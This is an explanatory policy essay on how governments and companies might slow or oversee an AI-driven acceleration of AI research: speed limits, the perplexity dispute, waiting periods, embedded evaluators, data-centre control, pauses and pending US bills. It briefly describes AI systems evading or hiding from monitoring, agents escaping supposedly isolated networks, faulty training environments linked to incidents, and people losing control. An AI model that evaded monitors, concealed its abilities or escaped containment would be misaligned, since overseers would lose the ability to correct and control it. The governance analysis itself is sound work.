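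A speed limit is hard to enforce over short periods. Scores on Anthropic's index rose by roughly 15 points a year before the recent acceleration, or 1.25 points a month. Two versions of what seems to be the same model can differ by more than that, so a regulator couldn't tell from one month's scores whether a company had broken the limit. A yearly check would be more reliable, but a company moving at ten times the allowed pace could use up its year's allowance in about five weeks.

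A ceiling avoids this problem because a regulator needs to know only whether a model is above it. But someone has to decide when to raise the ceiling, and companies could keep collecting better methods in the meantime. They might then use all those methods at once, creating the kind of overhang that critics of pauses worry about.

### The dispute over perplexity

Either kind of limit needs a measure of capability that companies can agree on. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

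If a model consistently gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might give the correct word a probability of one in four, giving it a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In base 2, these two models have losses of 3 and 2. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text.

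The measure has advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it is much better than compute for that reason.

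In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days after Pachocki's post, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the shared measure, but they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

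Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and reward. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

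| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. At the old rate of about 15 points a year, that is nearly a year and a half of progress. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

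Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level could therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Pretraining has improved a good deal since then, so such a limit would probably restrict companies more now than in 2024.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argues that a company could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Finally, he objects that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty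 ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's argument against a limit based only on loss is convincing. But Pachocki had suggested using loss together with other measurements, so they disagree less than it might seem. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

His additions have weaknesses too. Models outgrow capability tests, a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method. A rule that stopped companies when any one of the four measures crossed its limit would be harder to game than a limit on loss, but it would also stop companies more often when their models posed no danger.

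Nobody can yet set one number for all companies, because each also measures loss on its own text and in its own units. The companies could agree on a shared test, but they would have to keep its text out of every model's training data.

### Waiting periods and conditions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, a company should wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This wouldn't require as precise a measure of capability as a speed limit would.

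A fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. If going from one model to the next takes 90 days, a 30-day wait cuts the pace by a quarter. If AI shortens the work to ten days, the same wait cuts the pace by three-quarters. By Ord's theorem, a wait in every turn of the loop would also rule out growth to infinity, because no turn could be shorter than the wait.

In practice the effect would be smaller, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. Companies might also avoid the rule by making many small updates to a model instead of training a new one, or by describing research as ordinary product work.

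The waiting period is part of a broader plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

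In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A company in that position has an interest in rules that preserve its lead, even if its concern about the danger is genuine.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could instead set conditions for continuing automated research, such as reliable monitoring of the AI systems doing the work or wider consultation before a company goes further. But it is hard to decide what counts as reliable. If a company ran a million AI agents that together attempted 1,000 serious violations a day, monitors that caught 99% of them would still miss ten a day. Tests would also provide little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

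### Evaluators inside companies

Someone would need to check whether companies were following any such rules. Outsiders can't do this by testing only public models, because companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test systems before internal use, or place auditors inside companies. They compare this to the way American regulators supervise nuclear plants and banks.

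METR's work at Anthropic was an early trial of this kind of access, but the company could refuse requests and redact the report. A law could give evaluators a right to the data and let them share it confidentially with a regulator, which would protect trade secrets.

Evaluators would still need to work faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In that time, a company moving at 10x would make about two years' worth of progress. Permanent teams with direct access to a company's records could report sooner, but they might become too friendly with the people they supervise. They could only warn about a dangerous experiment unless the law gave them, or someone they reported to, the power to stop it.

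### Oversight of data centres

That power could operate through data centres. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments increase oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and work with operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular experiments. An operator such as a cloud company could then stop one experiment without also shutting down computing for hospitals and banks.

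How much this would slow research depends partly on the earlier dispute about whether labour can replace compute. Suppose people do all the research, labour and compute matter equally at the start, and a government cuts compute for experiments by 90%. Research output falls to 18% of its previous level if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, to 32% if it is 1, and to 43% if it is 2. So the more easily researchers can do without compute, the more likely an explosion is and the less effective control over compute would be.

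But AI systems that do research need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. If AI did all the research, cutting a company's total compute by 90% would cut both research labour and experimental compute by 90%. Output would then fall to about a tenth in all three cases, assuming that working in parallel doesn't make researchers less productive. Data centres should therefore become a better point of control as AI takes over more of the work.

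The main weakness is that the same chips can serve customers or do AI research, and an operator may not be able to tell from outside which they are doing. An inspector would need some access to the software, and companies would resist this because it could reveal their methods. A company could also move its work to another country.

Chan and colleagues also propose running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder for AI systems to escape and for thieves to get in. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely on isolation alone, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated then.

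### Steering the research

Governments could try to redirect companies' research without reducing the total. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and promises to buy useful products once they are developed. These could support AI safety or treatments for neglected diseases.

Moving computing power from capabilities to safety research might slow capabilities less than people expect. Suppose a company uses 95% of its experiment compute for capabilities and 5% for safety. Moving a fifth of the capabilities share to safety would give safety researchers almost five times as much compute. Under the formula Greenblatt uses, capabilities software would progress only about 10% more slowly.

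This makes steering cheaper than a pause, and only whoever pays for it has to agree. But extra compute helps only if researchers have useful safety experiments to run, and companies could label ordinary product research as safety. Steering also does little to slow progress, so it would probably work best alongside some kind of limit.

### The case for stopping now

Paul Christiano thinks companies should go further and halt algorithmic research until they can protect their models and research secrets. In his interview with Patel, he argues that people will quite likely lose control of the AI systems at some point in a rapid explosion, and that companies will probably have to slow down before then. But if someone steals a model or the methods behind it, the thief could carry on after the company slows down. China, for example, might take a superintelligent system in the middle of the explosion.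 He thinks security has to come first because it may be too late to add it once slowing down becomes urgent.

Mowshowitz summarises the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready, with companies concentrating on those problems. Halting algorithmic research alone wouldn't stop AI from improving, because developers could still train larger models with existing methods. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, AI would improve at about half its old pace. That pace is roughly a quarter of METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October.

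A halt of this kind would be hard to verify. A large training run takes thousands of chips, but a researcher can think of a better method without any and test it on a few. Companies would also struggle to distinguish a new algorithm from a routine repair. Still, a company that stopped would have fewer new secrets to steal.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that if AI can replace human AI researchers in 2027, companies aren't on track to make it safe by then. They consider it extremely dangerous to let a misaligned system improve its successors. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

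A pause by one company would achieve much less than an industry-wide one. If the leader paused for six weeks while a rival two weeks behind kept going, the frontier would be delayed by only two weeks, and the former leader would end the pause four weeks behind. OpenAI said its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and it argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. An agreement among all the leading companies would solve this, but each would still have a reason to cheat. It might also need government approval, because competition laws often restrict agreements between rivals.

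Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument in his discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, which Patel published, is that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake if a pause began now. This is a serious practical objection, because a pause that most people considered unnecessary might collapse under commercial pressure, and its failure could make a later one harder to arrange. More capable systems might also give researchers better evidence about the danger and more help in reducing it.

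If people wait until the danger is obvious to most, they may have little time left to agree on anything, and someone may already have stolen a powerful model. Erdil's lower estimate, about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, is a reason to wait only if people can still stop later. He and Kokotajlo agree that even this probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

Any long pause would also delay AI's benefits, including medical treatments that could save many lives. This objection is weaker against security work, which would make a later pause possible without holding up existing products. Security work would also be useful even if Erdil is right and there is no explosion. It could slow research, for example by limiting who sees the best methods, but probably much less than a complete halt would.

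### Agreements between countries

An American pause would do little to reduce the danger if China took the lead, and Chinese leaders would have the same worry about the United States. Chan and colleagues want countries to develop verification tools in advance, so that each could slow down without fear of falling behind.

Large data centres are the easiest things to inspect because of their size and power use. Training runs are harder to inspect, especially as they become more efficient. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and 凤凰网 adds that many used far fewer. An agreement that covered only runs above that size would have missed most of those models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already criticised laws for assuming that more capable AI comes from larger pretraining runs.

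Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A run of 10^26 calculations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days, and a run of 10^25 would occupy 10,000 chips for the same time. A company or government with several hundred thousand chips could do the smaller run alongside its ordinary work. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

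Politics is probably a bigger obstacle at present. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty.

Countries could start with less demanding steps. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early warning signs and running war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They also want governments to state whether and how they would deter another country from greatly expanding automated AI research. A clear threat might discourage a dangerous race, but it could also accidentally start a conflict. Software progress is hard to see, and a government might mistake an ordinary new data centre for an attempt to trigger an explosion.

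Every power to slow AI could also give someone an unfair advantage. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow every company except one it favoured. Similarly, a powerful state could demand that other countries limit their AI development while secretly continuing its own. Independent inspectors, published rules and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, but would also slow down decisions.

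### The law in December 2026

In early December 2026, no American federal law limited how fast AI capabilities could grow. The main national arrangement was a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies agreed in September. It includes independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, being optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. But according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

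Some laws already require AI companies to report on safety. Chan and colleagues examined rules that include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that the rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in companies' own research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore comply and still tell outsiders little about an acceleration.

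Three bills in the US Congress would go further. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they could affect the pace of research.

| Proposal | Main feature | Relevance to an acceleration |
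|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Relies on evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Could stop a particular model but sets no speed limit |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A company might still use an unreleased model for research |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Acts directly on the pace of progress |

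The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally caused to others. It comes closest to what Chan and colleagues propose, but it was still a draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers before then. Even at a steady pace of 2x, the field would make three years' worth of progress in those 18 months.

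### Acting before the acceleration or during it

A measure that would work before an acceleration can be useless once it is under way. Beforehand, governments have time to pass laws, companies can improve their security and countries can test ways of checking on each other. It is also less clear at that stage whether an acceleration will happen, so it is harder to persuade people to accept the drawbacks of these measures. During the acceleration the evidence will be much better, but most institutions will be too slow to use it.

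Suppose a regulator takes two weeks to receive a warning, four to investigate it and two to decide what to do. If AI is advancing ten times faster than before, it makes as much progress in those eight weeks as it used to make in about a year and a half, and the decision may concern a system that the company has already replaced. If the regulator can suspend the research within a day and investigate afterwards, the field makes at most ten days' worth of progress at the old pace before the suspension.

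Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. A law could state which signs would trigger a temporary halt, who could order it and how data-centre operators would carry it out. To limit abuse and the harm from false alarms, the halt could expire after 30 days unless a court or a second agency renewed it. Anthropic found it difficult to decide whether it had doubled its pace, which suggests that the trigger shouldn't be a single number.

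METR's findings mean that some of this preparation may already have to happen during the acceleration. At 2x, ordinary institutions can still act, although AI advances twice as far as before during each month of delay. At 10x, only the people and automatic systems with direct control over the computers could respond quickly enough, and at least some of those people would work for the companies that governments wanted to restrain.
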